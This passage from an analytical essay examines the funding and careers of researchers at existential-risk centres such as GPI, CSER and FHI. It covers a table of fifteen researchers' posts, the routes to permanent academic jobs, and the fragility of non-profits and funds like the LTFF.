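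LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, a job notice with a November 2026 deadline, offers two postdoctoral posts, ideally starting in September 2027. Each has four years of funding and pays £43,277 to £49,573 a year. The postdocs must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Research on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI is "desirable but not essential".

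With Mogensen, the two postdocs would make a group of three, a fifth the size of GPI's research staff in 2021. The notice does not name the funder. Mogensen's title, Associate Professorial Research Fellow, does not prove that the post is permanent. If the postdocs start on time, their funding will end in September 2031, and the group will then lose most of its staff unless it gets more money.

University centres outside this field also lose their funding. Times Higher Education's *King's Brexit thinktank to close after losing funding* (2026) reports that UK in a Changing Europe, at King's College London, will shut at the end of the year. Brexit is a much more familiar subject than human extinction, yet a centre that studies it is closing for lack of money, so GPI's closure is not in itself evidence that universities are hostile to research on the far future.

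### Fifteen careers

The table lists fifteen people who founded, led or worked for GPI, CSER or CFI, and for whom CVs, event listings, job notices or university pages show another employer or a later post. The roles date from different years because no single staff list covers all three centres. The last column describes the other or later job, not the role at the centre.

| Person | Role at the centre | Job elsewhere, or later job | Kind of post |
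|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | Co-founder of CSER | Professor at Cambridge, retired | Permanent, held first |
| Huw Price | Co-founder of CSER, director of CFI | Professor of philosophy at Cambridge when CSER began | Permanent, held first |
| Hilary Greaves | Director of GPI | Professor of philosophy, Oxford | Probably permanent, held first |
| Matthew Connelly | Director of CSER | Professor and vice dean, Columbia | Probably permanent, held first |
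| S. M. Amadae | Director of CSER | Political scientist, Helsinki | Tenured, held first |
| Eva Vivalt | Director of GPI | Economist, Toronto | Probably a tenure line, held first |
| Julian Jamison | Economist at GPI | Exeter | Held first, contract not stated |
| Mattie Toma | Visiting economist at GPI | Warwick Business School | Held first, contract not stated |
| David Thorstad | Fellow at GPI | Assistant professor of philosophy, Vanderbilt | Probably a tenure line |
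| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher at GPI | Toronto Scarborough | Rank and contract not stated |
| Andreas Mogensen | Assistant director of GPI | Research fellow, LSE | Contract not stated |
| Lucius Caviola | Psychologist at GPI | Assistant professor at CFI, Cambridge | Contract not stated |
| Charlotte Hammer | Assistant professor at CSER | Same post | Four years' funding, may become permanent |
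| Alexandru Marcoci | Assistant professor at CSER | Same post | Four years' funding, may become permanent |
| William MacAskill | Philosopher at GPI | Senior research fellow, Forethought Research | Non-profit |

Eight of the fifteen already had a university job outside the centre, or had retired from one. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes herself and Jamison as on leave from their universities and Toma as a visitor. None of the other seven clearly has a permanent post. Thorstad comes closest, but he would still have to pass a tenure review.

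These figures should not be read as success rates, because the sample is small and people with university jobs are much easier to find in academic records than people who joined a company or a government. For the same reason, the absence of AI companies from the table is not evidence that few researchers went to them. The fellows who matter most to the question, those who left quietly when their contracts ended, are the hardest to find.

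A better study would start with everyone who worked at a centre in a given year. GPI's report for 2021 lists seven new or incoming postdocs: Loren Fryxell, Benjamin Tereick, Jacob Barrett, Hayden Wilkinson, Adam Bales, Timothy Williamson and Thorstad. Only Thorstad is in the table. The share who got a tenure line would be 14 per cent if he was the only one and 71 per cent if four others did too, so researchers would have to follow all seven to know how well GPI served the people it hired.

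The count should also exclude the fourteen predoctoral placements that GPI lists, at universities including Stanford, Chicago, Oxford and Zurich. Predoctoral researchers in economics usually go on to a PhD, so most of these people will not be able to compete for permanent posts for years.

The table includes none of FHI's researchers. Some left with its governance team in 2021, and several junior researchers spent time in government advising on technology policy. Sandberg says that the people who left during the freeze have gone on to "great things" and credits FHI with helping to produce new non-profits. As a former colleague, he may well be right about their talent, but his praise doesn't show how many found secure jobs.

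### Three routes to a permanent post

People who work on existential risk are most secure if they already hold a permanent post. Rees, Price and Greaves were professors before their centres opened, so their income never depended on the new subject, and the centres paid little or nothing for their posts.

However, a centre has to share such people with their main employers, and the security of having a job to return to also makes it easier for a director to leave. When Vivalt took over GPI, she planned to return to Toronto in the autumn to teach. Connelly went back to Columbia well before his term at CSER ended.

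Another route is a post in an ordinary university department. Thorstad's CV shows that he finished a PhD at Harvard in 2020, spent three years at GPI and joined Vanderbilt's philosophy department in August 2023. The PhilEvents listing for the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* in December 2026 gives Tarsney's employer as the University of Toronto at Scarborough.

Both have written about questions that philosophers consider part of their field. In "The Scope of Longtermism", Thorstad argues that the far future rarely determines what we should do, because few options have large enough long-term effects. A government deciding whether to track asteroids might have such an option, but one deciding where to build a clinic probably does not. He adds that people are unaware of many of their options, so they may be unable to consider an action that could transform the far future.

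Thorstad and Mogensen also wrote about "robust satisficing", a rule for making decisions when nobody can give reliable probabilities. The rule is to choose an option that does well enough across many possible futures, even if another does better in some of them. Suppose a city has two designs for a flood wall. One gives excellent protection in nine of ten forecasts and fails in the tenth, while the other gives adequate protection in all ten. A city following the rule would choose the second. Thorstad and Mogensen consider whether the rule implicitly relies on probabilities, and whether "good enough" is ever a better aim than "best".

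A philosophy department can judge this work without deciding whether existential risk is a field, as research councils could when they gave grants to social scientists. Thorstad's example also suggests that donor money can lead to a conventional career indirectly, by giving someone three years to write papers. It is hard to say how much difference this made for him, since a philosopher with a Harvard doctorate might have found a good job without GPI.

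This route protects the scholar more than research on the subject. A department that gives Thorstad tenure need not employ anyone to work on existential risk after he leaves, and he could move to another subject himself. His work also largely criticises the arguments for giving these risks priority. That criticism is valuable to the field, but a university that employs him has not necessarily decided to support the research he criticises.

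The rarest route to a permanent post is to be hired specifically for work on existential risk. None of the fifteen people in the table has such a post. Hammer's and Marcoci's posts at Cambridge come closest, because their main purpose is to lead a degree in global risk, but the posts will become permanent only if the university is satisfied with the degree's finances. The sample is small, so a permanent post may exist under another name, such as a chair in resilience or disaster policy.

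### Outside Oxford and Cambridge

In the United States, Open Philanthropy's grants to programmes at Stanford and the University of Chicago paid mainly for fellowships rather than permanent academic posts. Two professors led the Stanford programme alongside their other work, much as Rees and Price did at CSER, so the university could teach the subject without hiring anyone for it.

Elsewhere, universities seem to house this research mostly in ordinary departments. The French and Danish grants for research on attitudes to extinction went to social scientists who already worked at universities in Versailles and Aarhus. The pattern is similar among philosophers. Orri Stefánsson, for example, worked at Stockholm University and Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies when he gave GPI's 2021 annual lecture in memory of Derek Parfit, a philosopher known for his work on future generations.

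The eight speakers PhilEvents lists for the December 2026 workshop in London are just as scattered, each from a different university: LSE, Southampton, Oxford, Stockholm, Rutgers, North Carolina, New York and Toronto. Their subjects include AI and how to compare the interests of different kinds of minds, so not all of them study existential risk. The listing doesn't include their contracts or funders. Still, it shows that people can take part in this research without a centre for it at their own university.

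Whether that is enough depends on what they do between workshops. GPI's collection *Essays on Longtermism* is encouraging. By late 2021, outsiders had agreed to write 29 of the 33 planned chapters, and the book appeared in 2025. But GPI organised the book, and few scholars will spend years editing other people's work without pay. A network can survive the loss of one institute, but it may produce much less once nobody has the job of coordinating it.

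For Germany, Sweden and most other countries, a proper comparison would need each centre's accounts and its staff's contracts. Counting institutes alone would be misleading, because a government could pay for a large centre without creating any permanent posts, and a university with no centre might employ several tenured professors who work on extinction.

### Independent non-profits

Researchers can also work outside universities. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk introduces MacAskill as a senior research fellow at Forethought Research, which is independent of Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose to be independent to escape FHI's restrictions. Sandberg joined the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a disaster that disrupts the world's food supply.

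A non-profit can hire a biologist without asking philosophers to assess the appointment. It can also accept a donation in days and pay for software engineers, which Jan Kulveit could not easily do at FHI. Larger non-profits sometimes lend administrative staff to new ones, a service FHI's host faculty was reluctant to expand.

But a non-profit has no student fees or public teaching grant to fall back on. It can offer a researcher an open-ended contract, but if its main donor leaves, it can honour that contract only until its reserves run out. A small non-profit also may not qualify to host research-council grants, and it cannot award its own PhDs. Staff who have spent several years writing reports for governments instead of journal papers might find it harder to return to a university.

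Funders can be fragile too, even when they have money. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on the long-term future, have decided to step back and close it. In *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*, they explain that donors had trusted this particular group to choose the grants, so they didn't think it right to hand the fund to others. Researchers were therefore losing a source of grants because its managers were stepping back, even though the fund still had money.

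EA Funds, the organisation behind the old fund, has launched a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects that reduce the risks from powerful AI. The new fund overlaps heavily with the old one, and some of the previous managers will continue to make grants part-time through other bodies. People who work on AI may hardly notice the change, but someone who studies food supplies after a nuclear war would have to seek funding elsewhere.
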